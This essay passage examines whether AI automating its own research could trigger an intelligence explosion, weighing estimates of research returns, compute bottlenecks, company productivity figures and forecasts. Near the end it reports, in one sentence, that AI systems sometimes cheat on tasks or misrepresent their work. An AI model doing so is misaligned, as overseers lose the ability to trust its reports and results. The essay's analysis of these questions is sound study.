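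Computing power would also grow for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI*, a study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), examines how AI might advance from human-level ability to systems more capable than large organizations of people. They estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute," meaning computing power adjusted for better software. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

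Genewein and colleagues leave open how much this would achieve. If effective compute grows exponentially but each further gain in ability needs exponentially more of it, as Chollet's argument suggests, ability would rise only linearly. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially, and self-improvement could make it grow faster still. They call sustained growth towards a singularity a strong assumption and expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape. But they say nobody knows where those obstacles will begin to matter, and they consider it an open research question whether the obstacles will be negligible or substantial.

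Growing computing power also changes what happens when r is below one. In the earlier equation, AI research on a fixed stock of computers then slows down indefinitely. If the stock grows at a steady rate, research effort grows at that rate plus the rate of software progress, and software eventually settles at:

growth of software = growth of computing power × r / (1 − r)

With an r of 0.3, software improves less than half as fast as computing power grows. With an r of 0.5, the two grow at the same rate, and with an r of 0.8, software grows four times as fast. The closer r is to one, the more the feedback amplifies growth that comes from outside the loop.

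If investment stopped rising and only the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware continued, an r of 0.5 would mean software also improved 1.5-fold a year, slower than the estimated threefold pace of recent years. An r of 0.8 would mean about fivefold a year, a marked acceleration. The forecast therefore depends heavily on r even among values below the threshold for an explosion.

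## Estimates of the returns to research in software and AI

To estimate r for software, researchers usually measure how much less computing power a newer program needs to do the same job, since software has no equivalent of a transistor count. If last year's language model took 90 days to train to a certain test score on a given set of computers, and this year's takes 30, software efficiency has tripled. Researchers then divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, as with chips.

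The growth rates in this work are natural logarithms, on which scale doubling in a year is 0.69 and tripling is 1.1.

### One company, five answers

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculate r for OpenAI since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimate that language models' training efficiency grows threefold a year, a log growth rate of 1.1. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, a log growth rate of 0.85. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3, which is high enough for self-improvement to accelerate.

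But OpenAI's spending on computing grew faster still, by 1.3 a year, and its researchers need computing for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill give computing two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. Research effort then grew by 1.15 a year, and r drops to 0.96. Two more series come from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Here is what each one does to the answer if efficiency triples every year:

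| Measure of research effort | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.2-fold | 5.3 |
| Software researchers, inferred from an economic model | 2.1-fold | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing combined | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's computing alone | 3.7-fold | 0.85 |

A count of one company's staff leaves out the academics and competitors whose ideas the company borrows. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this makes the estimate of r too low, because research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly. A sector-wide count can err the other way if many of the people counted contribute nothing to the best systems.

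### From chess programs to language models

An early attempt to estimate r for several kinds of software came from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting the idea production function to data. They warn that the resulting estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable. Forethought, in its report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists Epoch's central estimates for five areas, and Ho and Whitfill later added language models:

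| Area | Estimate by | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | – |
| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | – |
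| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |

The intervals are 90 percent intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95 percent interval from the published margin of error. Ho and Whitfill also give a 90 percent interval for reinforcement learning, from 0.4 to 2.7.

Chess has the best data on progress, because programs play each other and their ratings form a series over time. For image recognition and language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that it was constant. Chess is also the only area with a central estimate below one, which casts some doubt on the higher estimates. But chess programs aren't much like language models, and one area isn't enough to determine whether the higher estimates are right.

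The estimate for language models also relies on a weak measure of research effort, the number of published papers on language processing and deep learning. This count can miss relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, commonly uses residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to work on computer vision. The count also reveals little about the people who train models.

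Forethought's own range for r is 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli. In its report, Forethought regards measured training efficiency as only a partial measure of progress, because developers also improve models after the main training run, for example with better prompts or tools. A single such improvement often helps as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. Forethought considers entirely new abilities even more important.

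For language models, Forethought's report starts from Epoch's finding that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The report assumes 6 months for both, which is between the two figures. With OpenAI's staff growth as the input, the 8-month figure gives an r of 1.2, the 6-month figure 1.6 and the 3.6-month figure 2.7.

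Other choices lower the estimate of r. Epoch's estimate for image recognition uses an efficiency doubling time of 9 months, but OpenAI had earlier found 16 months for a somewhat shorter period. If research effort grew equally fast in both periods, using OpenAI's figure would lower r from 1.4 to 0.8.

An r below one wouldn't necessarily make AI research slow. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7, machines have just taken over all the research, and software efficiency doubles in the first month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but the first five still take only about 300 days in total and make the software about 30 times as efficient.

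*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly progress would speed up after full automation for higher values of r. It averages Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and starts with an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about a year and a half, provided that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

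That date depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is accurate even though the data can't determine either parameter. If both parameters were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

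### Whose progress was it?

Computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may be due to the added computing power. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would lack that growth.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how large the correction could be. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, so computing was 59 percent of the total. That figure rises to about 75 percent if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their stock compensation and a broader range of research costs. They take the midpoint, two-thirds, and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and computing. Doubling the thinking alone then raises research effort by only 26 percent, and the relevant r is a third of the measured one. The estimate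 falls from 1.9 to 0.6 for language models and from 1.3 to 0.4 for image recognition.

The correction would bring all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below the threshold of one, but some plausible values would remain above it. The interval for language models extends to 3.2, and a third of that is slightly more than one.

The correction may also be too large. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments in the past. If software efficiency doubles and a useful experiment needs half as much computing as before, the same machines can run twice as many experiments. The amount of thinking and the number of experiments then both double, so no correction is needed.

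More efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers only if they can keep testing ideas on models of the same capability. If they must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, more efficient software lets a laboratory train a better model with the same computers, but testing ideas for that model takes as much computing as before.

### One dataset, two opposite results

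Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking and computing substitute for each other in AI research. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

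Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and labor of 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee. At that elasticity, thinking can readily replace computing, so a shortage of computing wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

In another version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and the input is the number of such experiments. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu find that for any elasticity below one, software alone could produce an explosion only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find.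 They consider this fairly implausible.

The same history can support both results, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. It employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each and runs ten experiments at $1 million each. Some years later, wages have doubled and the price of computing has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but the best models are 100 times larger, so a full-sized experiment costs $10 million. The laboratory still employs 100 researchers and runs ten experiments.

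Its researchers now use 100 times as much computing power because the price of computing fell 20-fold relative to wages, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. If the input is instead measured in experiments, the price of an experiment rose fivefold relative to wages and the number per researcher didn't change, which implies an elasticity of zero.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-sized experiments is the same for every company and year. The estimate near zero therefore reflects changes in headcount and contains no information about whether laboratories ran more experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the result badly wrong.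 The basic model has better data, but they note that if it were correct, accounting for the size of the best models shouldn't have changed the answer.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch said it knew of "no good estimate" of how far experiments and insight depend on each other. In Forethought's example between the two extremes, the elasticity is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, which is a high ceiling.

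### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records and should now run experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. If groups with a tenth as much computing found nearly as many improvements, computing could hardly be a severe bottleneck.

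That test wouldn't show whether the improvements work in large models, so Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms that help small models carry over to larger ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, since an explosion could be less likely if much of it comes from data. But AI systems might also improve data by filtering it or generating new problems.

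The experiments are limited because only a few companies can afford to test an algorithm at the scale of the best models. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that the work would add much to existing machine-learning research and would rather study which real research tasks AI can't yet do and why.

### How fast does AI software improve?

The estimates of yearly progress differ even more than those of research effort. The table, which draws on figures in Tadepalli and in Chan and colleagues, includes the r that each would give if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's figure for staff at leading laboratories:

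| Kind of efficiency | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, only improvements that help at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training language models, all improvements in the same study | 2.2-fold | 0.9 |
| Training image recognition to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running language models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
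| Training, inferred from many benchmarks together | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |

The last column shows how sensitive r is, but its values aren't proper estimates. Most of the training figures cover about a decade of progress, while the staff figure covers only the years since late 2022, when the laboratories were growing unusually fast.

The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen much faster than any of these rates, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper, or when a company spends more on training a small model that costs less to run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), removed the effect of hardware from the prices of openly available models, which left the 3.2-fold gain in the table (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8).

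Most estimates of r use training efficiency, but the cost of running AI systems matters most directly for self-improvement. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on the two measures.

The two lowest figures come from another study by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. According to Tadepalli, the innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for improvements that help equally at any size. The transformer, for instance, helps large models much more than small ones.

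So most of the measured progress might not have appeared if computing power had stayed at its 2012 level. Chan and colleagues infer that existing estimates of r are probably too high for a period when computing power grows slowly or not at all.

Progress on today's computers wouldn't necessarily slow to 9 percent a year. Someone who had the computers of 2023 in 2012 could in principle have obtained the full 6,930-fold gain without adding more. A laboratory with a fixed but very large stock of computers may likewise have many improvements left to find at that scale, or it may already have found the easy ones. These data can't show how many remain.

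### Cheaper work and new abilities

Efficiency figures also leave out things that AI couldn't do at all before. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. But the usual economic model then treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

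Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more computers. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

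Each condition has its own returns ratio with a threshold of one. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates a ratio of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The growth rate used in this estimate is a weighted average of four figures from the table above, with half the weight on running costs and a sixth each on image recognition, language-model training and the improvements that help at any scale. Leaving out the last figure would raise the ratio to about 1.26, so how far the ratio exceeds one depends on the weight given to each study.

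Tadepalli measures AI capability by the "time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software and the rest to computing power. The calculation also depends on how research work is spread across short and long tasks. Based on METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

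The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60 percent figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30 percent and the ratio to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most research, and a program scores the results, so AI may take over real research more slowly.

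Both ratios exceeded one in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input at random from a range of plausible values. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

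Separating the two kinds of progress is an improvement, because a company can make a model ten times cheaper without making it more capable. But Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so an AI with better judgement than any human scientist counts only as a more efficient scientist. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's result for full-sized experiments is right, progress could stall even with both ratios above one.

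### Applying human records to machine researchers

When computing power and research staff were both growing, returns to AI software research were probably much higher than the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the American economy. Nearly all the central estimates lie between 0.8 and 4. But most of the intervals include 1, and Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing power would lower their estimates to about 0.4 to 0.6, not far above the figure for the economy. The evidence is compatible with both an explosion and a fairly rapid slowdown.

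More years of the same data would narrow the intervals, but the estimates might still not apply to automated research, because almost all the researchers in the data were human. Economists developed the idea production function for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but a laboratory that automated its research might increase its workforce a thousandfold in a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation has no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. It therefore implies that infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford would produce infinite progress in five minutes, without waiting for experiments to finish.

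Automation also makes AI labour an input to research. A laboratory can use its computers to run experiments or AI researchers, and the budget figures behind today's estimates don't separate the two uses. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could then estimate the returns to AI labour separately for the first time.

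## What has been observed where AI does research

Until recently, forecasts of how AI would affect research relied on data about human researchers. Since 2025, AI companies have used their own models to do much of their research, and many scientists elsewhere have adopted the same tools. If slow or scarce human thinking was the main constraint on research, results should now be arriving faster. Otherwise, researchers would produce more code, drafts and experiments without reaching results much faster.

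### What the companies count

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own research in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, and OpenAI did the same in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its research Claude carries out, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The companies chose these measures and collected the data themselves:

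| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines of merged code per engineer per day |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Research and development that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Over 90% | Research and development in which Claude leads or collaborates |
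| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of AI agents' running time per day of human work |
| OpenAI, six months to summer 2026 | Over half | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person had to intervene |

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. Anthropic considers 80 percent a cautious estimate, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated. But it calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity.

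The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic assessed this from Slack messages and other work records. The share of work Claude leads has risen very quickly from 1 percent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude doesn't yet work without people in any area Anthropic measured.

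The share of research work that Claude leads is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26 percent it leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup depends on how much human time each task still takes, which the index doesn't measure.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, and people still choose the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

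### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, let them produce four times as much as they could have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excluded jobs they would have skipped without Claude. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so counting them as four years saved would greatly exaggerate the gain.

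Anthropic itself suspects that the fourfold estimate is too high. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an influential 2025 study in which AI made software developers less productive, and a 2026 METR survey of technical workers with estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

The companies' own assessments nevertheless rely heavily on surveys. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests.

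Faster researchers don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it does before overall progress doubled. If AI already makes them four times as fast, that implies they would have to work about forty times as fast as they would without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure, but also argues that working five times as fast would be enough to double progress.

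The two sides are closer than those numbers make them look. If research consists of human work and fixed steps such as waiting for computers, Anthropic's estimate implies that human work takes up 51 percent of the time, and Redwood's implies 63 percent. Neither has published measurements precise enough to settle a 12-point difference. On either view, a real fourfold gain would already have made progress 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, so AI can have barely affected the pace only if the true gain is much smaller or fixed steps take more of the time.

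### Tasks with a clear score

Companies can test models more reliably on tasks where a computer measures the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

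The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, started from code that people had already improved many times. Over the contest's history, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR worked out from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people spent about 16 hours on each further 1 percent improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500.

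METR then let six AI models work on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. It estimated that spending the same money on people would have produced about a 4 percent improvement, but stressed that this estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents made only small contributions. Even with that uncertainty, the contrast with Anthropic's test is large. Models that greatly improve unoptimized code may add little to code that experts have already optimized, and the best AI training software is more like the optimized code.

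Claude has also done well on a more open problem, which was to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent means the strong model performs no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means it performs as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two people reached 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed and ran their own experiments, reached 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000.

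The agents spent 800 hours on this, roughly ten times as long as the two people, although the agents worked in parallel. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents did the part of research that usually takes up most of a scientist's time.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer better 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

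Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' answers only about 20 percent of the time. If one decision in ten is bad, Mythos Preview would improve on the researcher at about a quarter of all decisions. That could make it a useful adviser, but it isn't yet evidence that a laboratory should let it make the decisions.

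### Where the delay moves

Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff merged more code. Suppose a colleague needs five hours to review an engineer's weekly code. If AI lets the engineer produce eight times as much, the review takes 40 hours, which is the colleague's whole week. A company can then let the code wait, review it less carefully, or find a faster reviewer.

Anthropic responded by having Claude check every change first. When Anthropic tried this check on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. That is impressive for code written by strong engineers, but the check would have missed the rest. Tests written in advance don't remove the need for review either. A 2026 study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that many AI-written changes that pass the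 tests in SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, would not be good enough to merge.

Agents have removed some delays by doing work that used to require scarce human attention. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

Other kinds of human work have become relatively scarce. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, even though their use has grown in every category of research. Anthropic's staff have more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Anthropic argues that poor judgement needn't hold AI back much, because great insights such as the transformer are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument for automating the routine work, but it also implies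 that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run, which is limited by its computing power as well as by how fast its researchers think.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, one group of training workloads used 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for computing power. Those experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced, but if ideas had been the main shortage, more machines would have stood idle.

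OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Their computing power had also grown a lot, and the company doesn't separate the effect of that growth from the effect of AI.

The last delay is adoption outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. An economist who measured research productivity by economic growth would see almost no sign of the change in how AI companies work.

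### Proofs and laboratory experiments

Checking results limits research more in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If an AI system produces 1,000 attempted proofs and ten are correct, the program can find those ten without a mathematician reading the other 990. But finding ten drugs that work among 1,000 proposed by an AI system takes years of trials with patients.

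The same difference affects how models learn. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on models learning from their own successful attempts. Feedback in biology is slower, less clear and more expensive. AI should therefore improve faster at mathematics and produce results there sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to solve old mathematical puzzles while messier fields move slowly.

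This makes mathematics the best place to learn what happens when thinking is plentiful, but a poor guide to the rest of science. Even in mathematics, a program can check only the statement it is given. A person has to confirm that the formal version matches the intended theorem, and no existing program decides which theorems are worth proving. Informal proofs that haven't been checked this way still need expert readers, who are as scarce as before.

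AI research is somewhere between the two. Software can time a training run or score a model within hours, so agents get clear feedback on small experiments. Finding out whether an improvement still works in the largest models takes much longer and costs far more.

### More papers on fewer topics

Castellacci and colleagues report a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as other researchers and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63 percent, and engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent, because AI-assisted work moved towards areas with a lot of data.

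Part of the gap between individuals may have existed already, since ambitious scientists at rich universities are probably more likely to adopt new tools. A study by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post before peer review, found smaller increases of 24 to 89 percent. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among authors whose first language wasn't English. That pattern suggests language models relieved a real constraint, the difficulty of writing in English, which has little to do with how hard discoveries are to make.

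The number of papers has risen sharply, but Castellacci and colleagues found no similar rise in measures of novelty and breakthroughs. Counting papers as ideas would therefore overstate the growth in research productivity. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex language used to indicate a better paper, but among AI-assisted papers it now indicates a weaker one. Reviewers who relied on polished writing to judge quality now have more papers to read and must read them more closely.

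Some papers also need checks that used to be unnecessary. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. AI may save each author time while editors, reviewers and readers spend more time checking.

A narrower range of topics could slow later progress even if every paper were sound. If 100 teams spread across 100 problems, each can find something new. If AI draws them all towards the 95 problems with the best data, they finish more papers, but they duplicate more of each other's work and no one works on the other five problems. This would appear as a lower λ in the idea production function. A decline of under 5 percent in the range of topics is too small to cancel a large gain in individual output, so how much it matters depends on whether the neglected problems are important.

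### A loop that is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI's contribution to its own progress is large enough to keep growing, which observations of researchers and papers don't show. They call the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration," the point at which AI progress speeds up even if companies add no more people, computers or other outside inputs.

The condition for it is that the product of three numbers exceeds one:

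r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

All three are elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues set r to one because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling a model's training computation adds about 4.5 points to the score, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. Each extra point therefore requires about 15 percent more efficiency and, with r at one, about 15 percent more research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

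Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still roughly zero. If researchers have become four times as productive since then, each point raised their output by an estimated 9 percent, compounding.

The fourfold figure, which describes how much more people produce, comes from Anthropic's poll, so 9 percent is probably too high. If thinking has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it, a 9 percent gain for researchers would add about 3 percent to research effort, far below the threshold.

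Other assumptions favour acceleration. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for r in language models, the threshold drops to about 8 percent, slightly below the estimated gain of 9 percent. That gain is also an average, and it may have changed over time. If the whole fourfold improvement had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 percent, above the threshold even with r at one. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That report doesn't give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.3 to 30 percent.

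In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of the group call the calculation "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements are missing. A company could estimate the gain per point directly by giving one model to half its researchers and a slightly better one to the other half.

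AI capabilities have already started improving faster, but the change came too early for AI systems doing research to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90 percent faster than before. Claude Code was released ten months after the change. Epoch AI associates the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error. People seem to have produced it by finding a new method and spending more on it.

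Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. The other part would eventually use most of the computing power, just as fixed steps come to take up most of the time in a research project. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve that part too.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low ones. This would explain why agents do well on code that hasn't been optimized and poorly on the NanoGPT record. If so, a burst of easy improvements when companies first use a new model could look like the start of an explosion in AI progress. But the next model may reach higher apples, so the comparison explains a pause better than a permanent limit.

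### The September 2026 assessment

Chan and colleagues published the broadest assessment of this evidence in September 2026. Their group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less, which doesn't require the infinite growth that some models predict.

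They base much of their account of what has already happened on the company figures on code and research. They add that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, while those of 2023 managed tasks that take experts seconds. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

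They tentatively forecast that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people months. The forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and depends heavily on how fast that horizon doubles. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. By mid-2028, this would grow to just over a month of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, as it did in earlier years, and to nine months if it doubled every four months. It would reach nearly four years if it doubled every three months, the pace that Chan and colleagues give for the period since 2024.

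Every version assumes that skill at well-specified test tasks carries over to research, where part of the work is deciding what the task should be. METR's current tasks also become too short to test the best models once their time horizon reaches around 16 hours, so the trend is hardest to check for the models that matter most.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, each day. On one research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens for tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models. Running that many AI researchers would also take all of the computing power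 that serves OpenAI's customers.

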